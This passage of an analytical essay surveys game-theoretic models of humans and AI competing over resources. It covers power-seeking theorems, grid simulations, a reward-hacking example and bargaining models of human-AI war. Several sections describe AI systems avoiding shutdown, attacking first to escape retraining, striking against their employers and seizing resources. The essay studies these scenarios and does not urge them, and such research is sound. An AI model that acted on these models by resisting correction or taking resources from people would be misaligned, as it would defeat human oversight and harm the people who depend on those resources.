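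Binding plans may leave one side with almost nothing even when they are efficient, meaning that no other plan would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Under an efficient plan, each player's consumption is multiplied each period by that player's discount factor and by the return on the stock, which is the same for both. If the discount factor is 0.5 for humankind and 0.99 for the AI, the ratio of human to AI consumption is multiplied by 0.5/0.99 each period, so it roughly halves. After ten periods it is about a thousandth of its starting value.

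Humans accept this in the model because they care so little about later periods that they prefer to consume early, so by their own standard they lose nothing. People born in the eleventh period might disagree, but the human player's discount factor gives their consumption hardly any weight. When the two sides react to the stock instead, humans consume about three times as much as AI indefinitely. The same stock and preferences can therefore lead to opposite long-run divisions, depending on whether the players can commit to a plan.

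### Punishment and the folk theorem

Players who remember the past can also follow an agreed plan for as long as neither breaks it, as both sides of the fish war can in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987). After a breach, both return permanently to their Markov-perfect equilibrium behaviour. The threat is credible because that behaviour is each side's best response to the other's.

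For two equal players at 0.95, this threat is easily strong enough to sustain the joint planner's outcome. A player that broke the agreement would take 39 per cent of the stock once instead of 26 per cent, and would then face the smaller stock forever. At a = 0.5 the agreement holds if the discount factor is above roughly 0.55. (The condition in Amir and Nannerup's paper has a wrong sign inside its last logarithm. As printed, it would let the agreement hold at any discount factor.)

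Humans at 0.5 and AI at 0.99 can sustain a more modest agreement. Humans could, for example, take 55 per cent and AI 17 per cent, which leaves 28 per cent of the stock instead of 20. Both sides consume more in the long run than without the agreement, and neither gains by breaking it. If humans had to cut back to 50 per cent while AI stayed at 17, they would do better by cheating. The less patient side limits what the two can agree on, however patient the other is.

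The folk theorem describes agreements like these. As Li and colleagues state it for repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone. The theorem does not automatically apply to dynamic games, because the stock changes over time. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* credits Dutta with proving a version for dynamic games in 1995.

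Under the theorem, patient players can cooperate, but they can also end up with many worse outcomes, including some in which they overuse the resource year after year. The theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than these outcomes. Like the repeated game in the first section, it also requires that the victim of a breach be able to retaliate.

Punishment requires detection too. According to Li and colleagues, a fine deters cheating when the probability of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain from cheating. In the payoff table of the first section, a side that draws heavily while the other draws lightly gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. A fine above 4 is therefore enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches, but it must exceed 20 if they catch only one in ten.

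The threat of permanent punishment can also end cooperation by mistake, if one side takes a bad year for the stock as cheating by the other. Li and colleagues describe graduated sanctions, which start mild and leave room to correct an error, as more robust. Cave also finds that repeated or severe breaches reduce how much cooperation threats can support.

Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of users grows. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, finds that threats can sustain cooperation only among a fairly small group of users when the fish move freely and discount rates are reasonable. The maximum size of the group is sensitive to the discount rate and to differences in the users' costs. AI systems and people would probably differ in their costs far more than two fishing fleets do.

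### When rivals do not overuse the commons

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all". In his example, herdsmen keep adding cattle to an open pasture until it fails. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, point out that his argument fits a resource open to anyone better than one with a fixed set of users. With open entry, new users arrive as long as there is a profit to make, and if existing users hold back, more newcomers join. A model with two players, humankind and AI, has a fixed set of users. If any company can start running AI systems on the same power supply, Hardin's open pasture may be the closer comparison.

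With a fixed set of users, even overuse is not certain. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, study Markov-perfect equilibria in games like Levhari and Mirman's and give an example in which the players use too little of the resource. The fixed-fraction solution derived above is therefore only one possible equilibrium. Economists often focus on it because they reach it by solving the game backwards from a last period and then moving that period further and further away.

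Strategies that depend only on the current stock can still contain a kind of threat, which helps explain how players can underuse a resource. Suppose each side would strip the resource as soon as the stock fell below a certain level. Both then have reason to keep the stock above that level, which may be higher than is efficient. Dutta and Sundaram prove that the players' payoffs always fall short of what they could achieve together, whether they use too much or too little, so a well-preserved resource does not show that the players are managing it efficiently.

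Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, finds infinitely many equilibria when the resource is productive enough. All of them lead to overuse, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before it declines. Observers who saw a century of careful management therefore could not tell from the record alone whether it would continue. Sorger also gives a condition under which it is an equilibrium for everyone to exploit the resource as fast as possible. The condition holds, for example, when there are enough players.

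Akao and Sorger go further and prove that almost any path of the resource, sustainable or not, is the equilibrium path of some game. The path must come from a rule under which small changes in today's stock cause only limited changes in tomorrow's. The more sharply tomorrow's stock responds to today's, the less patient the players may have to be. The proof starts from a path and then constructs preferences that produce it, including preferences about the stock itself. Far fewer paths would be possible if the players' preferences and the growth rule were already known, but for humans and AI the preferences are among the unknowns.

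### Another meaning of "farsighted"

In coalition theory, the study of how players form and leave groups, "farsighted" has a separate meaning that goes back to John Harsanyi in the 1970s and Michael Chwe in the 1990s. Suppose three users of a resource have a pact that gives each of them 4. If one leaves, it gets 5 and the other two get 2 each. Those two then prefer to dissolve the rest of the pact, which gives everyone 3. A shortsighted user leaves because 5 is more than 4, while a farsighted user stays because it foresees ending up with 3. This reasoning needs no discount factor, because only the final outcome counts, so a player can have this kind of foresight without being patient, and vice versa. Breton and Keoula's *Farsightedness in a Coalitional Great Fish War* (2012) applies this idea to coalitions in the fish war. Neither meaning is related to the "time horizon" that the evaluation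 group METR reports for AI systems, which measures how long a task they can complete.

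## What objective can a model plausibly give an AI system?

The players in the fish war want only to consume, and they never have enough. That may be a fair description of fishing fleets, but it is harder to choose an objective for AI, because nobody knows what goals future systems will have, and the choice can decide who ends up with the resource. A modeller can assume a fixed goal such as maximum output, a bounded goal that the system can fully achieve, or a goal that includes human welfare. A modeller who doesn't know the goal can instead assign probabilities to many possible goals and look for behaviour that suits most of them. (Evolutionary models avoid the choice, since selection can shape behaviour without any objective.)

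### Fixed goals and bounded goals

A fixed goal is the easiest to model. An AI system with Mohseni's straight-line payoff, for example, always gains from having more resources. Real systems fit this assumption less well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes "language agents", programs built around a language model that receive their objective in ordinary words from a user. Two copies of the same system can therefore have unrelated goals, and some of those goals will be small.

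This invented example compares a fixed goal with a bounded one. A power grid supplies 100 units a year. A steel factory uses 20 units and makes 1,000 tonnes a year, but each factory has a 10 per cent chance of standing idle all year, independently of the others. One AI system's goal is to make as much steel as possible. Another's is to make at least 1,000 tonnes, with no added value for making more.

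| Factories | Power used | Power left for humans | Expected steel (tonnes) | Chance of at least 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 900 | 90% |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 99% |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 2,700 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 3,600 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 4,500 | 99.999% |

If factories and power cost nothing, both systems build all five factories and leave humans without power. The system with the bounded goal builds the last three because they still raise its chance of success slightly.

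Now suppose each factory carries a penalty equal to 50 tonnes of steel for the first system and 5 percentage points of its chance of success for the second. The first system still builds five, because each adds 900 tonnes. The second builds only two, because a third would add only 0.9 percentage points. It uses 40 units of power instead of 100.

A bounded goal lowers a system's demand for a shared resource only if taking more has some drawback for the system, or if its designers tell it to stop once its chance of success is good enough. The drawback might be a price, or concern for the people who would otherwise use the power. If hitting the target counts as 1,000 tonnes, the third factory is worth 900 tonnes to the first system and 9 to the second. The second system would therefore need only a hundredth as much concern for people as the first to decide against building it.

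However, the bound applies to each system, not to their total demand. Five systems that each want 1,000 tonnes and each build one factory use the whole supply. If the number of AI systems can grow, their combined demand may have no limit, even though each is easy to satisfy.

### A goal that includes human welfare

Suppose an AI system divides one unit of resource, giving humans a share x and keeping the rest. Its own output equals what it keeps. Human welfare follows Mohseni's flattening curve with s = 5, so people with half the resource have about 92 per cent of the welfare they could ever get. The system puts a weight w on that welfare and maximises

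(1 − x) + w × (1 − e^(−5x))

When humans hold x of the resource, handing over a little more lowers the system's objective by 1 per unit and raises it by 5w × e^(−5x) per unit. This gain is largest when humans have nothing, where it equals 5w. If w is below 0.2, the gain is always less than 1, so the system keeps everything. If w is above 0.2, the system hands over resources until the gain falls to 1, at x = ln(5w)/5.

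| Weight w | Human share of the resource | Human welfare (maximum = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 60% |
| 1 | 32% | 80% |
| 2 | 46% | 90% |

If the AI system's objective gives people a weight below 0.2, the result is the same as if it gave them no weight. Above 0.2, people do fairly well with a modest share of the resources, because their needs level off and the AI system's do not.

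The threshold also rises as the system becomes more productive. If the system learns to get twice as much output from each unit, the threshold doubles to 0.4. A system that keeps its weight on human welfare at 0.5 would then cut the human share from 18 per cent to 4. A fixed weight therefore protects people less as AI improves, unless people's use of resources improves too.

The formula also assumes that the system measures welfare correctly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that human values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down" (cited in Taylor, 2016). Designers therefore tend to reward something easier to measure, and the system may improve the measure without helping anyone. For example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a simple simulated agent, tasked with minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, that put a bucket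 over its head and stopped watering them.

### Resources in places the AI has no interest in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to examine whether an AI system with no interest in people might leave them alone. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. One agent holds a pool of resources and divides them among the regions at every step. Its actions in each region may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total.

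The agent is indifferent to a region if its total utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and returns whatever it ties up. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent has resources to spare for a cheap lunch, adding it to a plan that took nothing from the region leaves the agent at least as well off, and strictly better off if the new resources are useful elsewhere.

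For instance, suppose the agent has 10 units of resources and can turn each into a tonne of steel in one region. People live in a second region, which the agent doesn't care about. Covering that region with solar panels ties up 2 units for a while, then returns them with 5 more. The agent makes 10 tonnes if it leaves the people alone and 15 if it doesn't. Even if it valued leaving them alone as highly as 3 tonnes of steel, it would still build the panels, because leaving them alone would be worth only 13 tonnes to it.

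The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is the only decision-maker, so other people appear only in the rules for how their region responds.
- Regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources.
- Only the final state counts, and its value is the sum of the values of the regions.
- Extra resources never do the agent any harm.
- The agent finds the best plan available.

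Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult, and that fully independent regions are not entirely realistic. For human-AI competition, a more serious limitation is that their model has only one decision-maker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade with others only while trade brings it more than force would. But how much the agent would lose by using force depends on how the others respond, and the modeller has to write those responses into the rules beforehand.

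An agent can also benefit from changing its goals when other players respond to them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent might choose to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. A model with only one decision-maker leaves out this reason for restraint.

### POWER: averaging over unknown goals

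Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an AI has a particular goal and show that its indifference to people doesn't protect those people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over many goals instead. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and define a number, POWER, to measure it.

In their setting an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a reward. For a state s and discount factor γ,

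POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over possible reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can collect starting from s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over starting there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted sum into an average reward per period.

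If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, an agent that has been shut down has a POWER of 0.5, because it stays in one state forever and the average reward there is 0.5. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 0.67, the average of the better of two random rewards. An agent that can reach any of nine states in one step and stay there has a POWER of 0.9.

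Turner and colleagues also prove results about which behaviour is optimal under "most" reward functions. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states (shutdown, room A or room B), and the states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown under most assignments. The general theorem makes the same comparison for any reward function by swapping its rewards among the states.

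The theorems apply to agents that already behave optimally in a finite environment whose state they can observe. They show that such agents tend to keep their options open and, if they care about their long-run average reward, to avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking POWER takes power from others.

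### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this question by simulating two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The agents move at the same time around a grid of cells. A state is the pair of the agents' positions, and each agent receives its own random reward in each state.

The researchers assume that AI learns much faster than people do, and they put this into the order of training:

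1. They draw a reward function for each agent.
2. The human agent learns its best behaviour while the AI agent moves at random, as if the AI were just part of nature.
3. They freeze the human agent's behaviour, and the AI agent learns its best response to it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER in every state.

The human agent's POWER therefore measures how well it does with habits it learned before the AI agent became capable.

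The correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states measures whether their interests conflict. A correlation of 1 means their POWER rises and falls together in exact proportion. A negative correlation means states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

The smallest grid is three cells by three, which gives 81 pairs of positions. When the two agents always have identical rewards, the correlation is exactly 1. The human agent has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914), because the more capable AI agent is working towards the same goal.

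When the two reward functions are unrelated, the correlation falls to about −0.5. The human agent now does best in the centre with the AI agent in a corner. The AI agent's POWER hardly depends on where the human agent is, because the AI agent has learned to exploit the human agent's fixed behaviour.

The researchers then made the goals more alike by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and unrelated rewards otherwise. The correlation in POWER rose smoothly and reached zero when that probability was about 0.2, so on this grid the goals had to overlap somewhat before the conflict disappeared. The 0.2 threshold depends on this way of mixing the goals. Correlation between rewards is a poor safety measure in general, because the two agents' rewards can be similar in most states even when the AI agent's favourite state is one of the human agent's worst.

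The second environment is a maze with 31 open cells. All the maze experiments use unrelated goals. Harris and Suo varied the discount factor and tested a rule that the two agents cannot occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation in POWER for each combination.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

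When the agents can share a cell, the farsighted pair is in less conflict than the shortsighted pair. Preventing them from sharing a cell reduces conflict between the shortsighted agents, because they restrict each other when adjacent and both do better apart. It increases conflict between the farsighted agents, because the AI agent can now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER is highest in exactly the positions that allow this.

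The researchers saw signs of this trapping only at discount factors somewhere above 0.9, and the signs appeared fairly abruptly. As in the fish war and the contest over capacity, the effect of patience depends on what the rules allow a patient player to do.

Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete. Their evidence is narrower than this may suggest, because the correlations describe which positions favour each agent, and the agents never compete for anything that runs out. When they can share a cell, they affect each other only because each agent's reward depends on both positions. Whenever the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a new set of rewards.

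The training order also gives the AI agent an advantage, since the human agent can never adapt to it. And a correlation doesn't measure how much POWER is at stake. In the maze with a discount factor of 0.1, moving the AI agent from a corridor to a nearby junction lowers the human agent's POWER only from 0.680 to 0.653. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples" and not on a systematic study.

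### Tarsney: useful for most goals, but a weak guide to behaviour

Tarsney asks whether power is useful for most goals, without assuming regions, grids or discounted rewards. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. He assumes only that the agent's goal ranks at least some outcomes differently, that no goal is ruled out in advance, and that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite.

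Under these assumptions, an agent that can keep all its existing lotteries and add new ones is more likely than not to do so. If the wider range extends the old one in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent almost certainly chooses it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney sees this as some support for the claim that agents will seek resources, although he says that treating any resource as useful for every goal requires a good deal of idealisation.

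But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with an unknown goal will probably do.

His proof works with three or more outcomes. With four, one option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half and leaves the rest at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees a satisfactory result, while the second gives one five times in six. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. No definition of power that ranks one option above the other would predict both choices. A system with a modest bounded goal resembles the first agent, so it may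 seek protection against a few bad outcomes more than it seeks growth.

The prediction that AI systems will seek power is stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what AI systems will do.

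Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. Rivalry arises when they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Tarsney doesn't settle when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Thorstad: from useful to catastrophic

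Thorstad objects to a later step in the argument than the one in which Tarsney finds some truth. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual arguments for AI catastrophe need the third claim and that their defenders have not established it.

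Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it. The weight w in the welfare example above represents this kind of concern for others. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may have somewhat undesirable goals, but he sees no good argument that they will care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower them to achieve those goals.

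He makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The theorems concern agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown, and concluding that such agents would disempower humanity requires a further argument.

Thorstad also describes a simple change to the environment that would reverse the result. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With eight Dreamland states and two ordinary rooms, a random assignment of rewards puts the best state in Dreamland 80 per cent of the time. If the theorems predict real behaviour, this would be an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about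 shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection concerns the meaning of "most" in the claim that most reward functions favour something. Swapping a decent person's rewards among possible actions would produce many reward functions that favour murder, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a murderer. Training shapes the values of AI systems, just as upbringing shapes people's. As evidence that today's systems understand morality, he reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer shows that the model recognised the harm, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act with real resources.

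An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also covers Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Thorstad objects that their theorem is mainly about how an agent trades off one value against another and adds little to familiar discussions of such trade-offs.

Tarsney wrote partly in response to the 2024 version and answers some of these points. His result about agents that keep all their old options and gain new ones doesn't depend on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't affect it. The result supports the claim that survival is useful, since an agent that survives usually keeps the option of doing nothing. He also argues that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about". But he doesn't defend the assumptions Thorstad disputes most, that AI systems will have random goals and that it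 will be hard to give them good ones. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions, but replied that it may still be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

Models of resource competition need a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. In the ecological model, humans declined because AI kept growing on a shared supply, without any attempt to disempower them. A modeller who adds an objective has to show only that AI systems would keep taking resources after people began to run short. Whether they would depends on how much weight they give to people, which a modeller can't derive from theorems about random goals. Tarsney and Thorstad agree that better predictions would need evidence about the goals that AI systems actually acquire. Tarsney adds that such predictions would also need estimates of how much an AI system would lose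 by seeking power over people.

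## When would humans and AI fight over resources, and when would they divide them?

An AI system that wants more of a shared resource can try to take it by force or bargain for it. In political science, the standard model of this choice between rival states is the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell developed further. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division is always better for both than a war. The model is meant to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

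In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker systems because they could do people little harm. He also leaves out much stronger ones, because a model of strategic conflict wouldn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. The AI systems also have to act together. Goldstein thinks they could start by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pool money and protect each other, and eventually form something like a government. A single powerful system or a swarm of copies could also fight a war.

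### The bargaining range

Suppose a shared resource is worth 1 in total. Humans would win a war with probability p, the winner would take whatever is left, and the war would destroy a fraction L of the resource. Humans can then expect p(1 − L) from fighting, and the AI side can expect (1 − p)(1 − L). Humans gain from any deal that gives them more than p(1 − L). The AI side gains from any deal that leaves humans with less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − L). The distance between these limits is

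1 − (1 − p)(1 − L) − p(1 − L) = L

The bargaining range is therefore exactly as wide as the fraction that war would destroy. With p = 0.6 and L = 0.2, humans expect 0.48 from war and the AI side expects 0.32. Any human share between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both. (Goldstein's printed formula for the upper limit is actually the AI side's value of war.)

This range depends on each side's chance of winning a war, so the present division can change even if peace holds. If humans hold 90 per cent of the resource and their chance of winning, p, is 0.6, the AI side would gain from a war, because it could expect 32 per cent instead of the 10 it has. Humans would do better to hand over another 22 per cent and keep 68 than to fight for an expected 48. If their chance of winning fell to 0.1, a peaceful deal would leave them with between 8 and 28 per cent, so they would lose most of the resource without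 a war.

### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on p, the chance that humans would win. Suppose humans put it at 0.7 and the AI side puts it at 0.4. With L = 0.2, humans want at least 0.56 of the resource and the AI side wants at least 0.48, which adds up to more than the whole. The bargaining range disappears whenever the two estimates differ by more than L/(1 − L), which is 0.25 here. If war would destroy half the resource, no disagreement could be large enough to prevent a deal. If it would destroy only 5 per cent, a difference of 6 percentage points would be enough to prevent one.

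Neither side can trust what the other says about its strength, because each gains by seeming stronger than it is. Suppose humans know only that the AI side is either weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.7 chance. A weak AI side would accept 0.24 of the resources and a strong one 0.56. If humans offer 0.56, they avoid war and keep 0.44. If they offer 0.24, they keep 0.76 when the AI side is weak, but a strong AI side fights and leaves humans with an expected 0.24.

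If humans think there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI side is strong, the low offer is worth about 0.60 to them on average. They make it and accept a 30 per cent risk of war. The low offer stays better until the chance that the AI side is strong reaches about 62 per cent. The AI side can't prevent the low offer by announcing that it is strong, since a weak AI side would announce the same thing to get 0.56.

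Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about p more than two states would. States have often fought before and know a good deal about each other's weapons. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Biological weapons may not affect software, and developers have little insight into how the AI systems they train will pursue goals.

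These are mostly reasons for uncertainty, and Goldstein accepts that two equally uncertain sides can still agree on the odds. His case therefore depends more on three other points: AI systems may interpret evidence differently from people, both sides have reason to bluff, and people may be overconfident. Leaders who assume that AI will always be docile in effect set p at 1. With L = 0.2, they could reach a deal only if the AI side also put the human chance of winning at 75 per cent or more.

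### A deal that the stronger side would later change

Two sides that agree about everything can still fight if they expect the balance of power to change. A deal between them can fail because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now, which is called a commitment problem.

The resource yields 1 unit in every period, and both sides have a discount factor d. The winner of a war gets the whole yield from then on, and the war costs each side a one-off amount c. The human chance of winning is p today and p − D from the next period onwards. An immediate attack is therefore worth this much to humans:

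p/(1 − d) − c

If humans wait, the most the AI side can offer them today is the whole yield, 1. From the next period it is stronger and offers them only enough to make them indifferent between peace and war. Waiting is then worth at most

1 + d × [(p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

Humans attack if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

dD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + c(1 − d)

The left side is what humans lose in later periods by letting the shift happen. The right side is what they gain by not fighting yet, which is a larger share of today's yield and a delay in the losses from war.

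Let d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 1. An immediate attack is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If D is 0.10, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so humans attack. If D is 0.05, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so they don't. Humans attack when D is above about 0.056.

The war at D = 0.10 is wasteful because both sides would do better under a permanent 55–45 split. The whole future yield is worth 10. War would leave humans 5 and the AI side 3, while the split would give them 5.5 and 4.5. After the shift, however, humans could expect only 4 from a war, so the AI side could cut their share from 55 per cent to 40 and they would accept it. Humans foresee this and attack while their chances are better.

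More patience makes this kind of war likelier:

| Discount factor | Loss of winning chance above which humans attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | They never attack |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 |

In the fish war, patient players left more of the stock for later. Here, patient humans care more about the later periods in which they would be weaker, and today's concession can't make up for that weakness. The one-off loss from war also matters less over a long future, but this explains only a little of the result. If war instead destroyed a fifth of the yield permanently, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.9 would rise only from 0.056 to 0.072, and it would still approach zero as patience increased.

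Other assumptions matter more. In the example, the AI side keeps everything both sides save by avoiding a later war. If the two sides shared those savings equally, the threshold would rise to 0.156, and humans would no longer attack at D = 0.10.

The example also assumes that the whole shift happens in one step. Suppose instead that the human chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten steps of 0.04. No single step would make humans attack, provided the AI side gives them enough of the yield to wait. With the same numbers, humans would get 86 per cent of the yield in the first period, 50 per cent in the tenth and 10 per cent from then on. Goldstein reports a similar conclusion from Fearon, who argued in 1996 that rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. Humans might therefore accept a large loss of power peacefully if it is gradual, even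 if they would fight over a much smaller sudden one.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI power to grow. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as developers trained larger models, and AI systems may increasingly help build their successors. Sudden new abilities and AI-built successors could produce the large steps that cause wars. But a jump in a test score doesn't necessarily mean that D has jumped, because a system can start to pass a test without becoming harder to defeat.

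Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. As in the contest over capacity, an AI side that receives more computing now can use it to become stronger later. Goldstein finds the same problem in disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. Any compromise that allowed some self-improvement would also shift some power.

### Keeping a war limited

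Goldstein's remaining cause of war concerns escalation. He supposes that each side can fight a limited war or a total one. If both fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, so it chooses limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

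Human enemies can reach that level of confidence without talking, through what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many focal points work because both sides have similar things to lose. For example, each side spares the other's cities to protect its own. AI systems might have no civilians or cities to spare, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

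The idea of such a list also counts against Goldstein's worry, because computing clusters are expensive and are in known places, so an AI side that relied on them would have something to lose. It may be easier to find new focal points than to make a believable promise about future power. Goldstein shows how familiar causes of war could be stronger between humans and AI, but he doesn't estimate how likely a war would be.

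### Attack or ignore

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for legal changes that could prevent such a conflict. Their basic game has the payoffs below, with the human payoff first.

| | AI side ignores humans | AI side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AI | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A human "attack" includes shutting an AI system down or retraining it to have different goals. Under present law, AI systems are property, and a company has good reason to replace one whose goals differ from the company's. A system that foresees being replaced has a reason to attack first.

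The exact payoffs are illustrative, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

If the AI side needed people to run power stations and repair its hardware, the order of payoffs could change. A successful attack might bring it only 2,500, and it would then prefer to leave peaceful humans alone. The dependence has to be mutual, though. If humans would get 2,500 from a successful attack but the AI side would still get 5,000, the AI side would attack whatever humans did, and humans would then do better to attack too.

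A game with more players can also produce a conflict that humanity as a whole would avoid. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while other people bear most of the risk of retaliation. Suppose the company gains 10 from a shutdown, but there is a 1 per cent risk of retaliation, in which the company would lose 100 and everyone else 10,000. On average the company gains 9, so it goes ahead, although humanity as a whole loses 91.

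Having many players on the AI side might help humans. Goldstein recalls Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. He therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways.

### Promises that might hold

Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment wouldn't deter AI systems in this game because the systems already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might do more to prevent conflict. In a modified game, humans can make an AI system work mostly for them but must respect that right. The AI system gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

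This arrangement is fragile. It works because there are 5,000 units to divide, and the two sides together need only slightly more than 4,000 to prefer it. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides. Humans would also become less safe if they treated AI systems more generously by leaving them alone, because the AI side could then gain 5,000 by attacking. Since humans give something up by respecting the right, AI systems would have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting it.

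A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead giving AI systems the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

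That figure ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the players are patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.99, the series is worth 300. Frequent trading raises d because less time passes between trades. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, about 176 trades a year would be enough, and a year's trades would be worth about a tenth of the prize from an attack.

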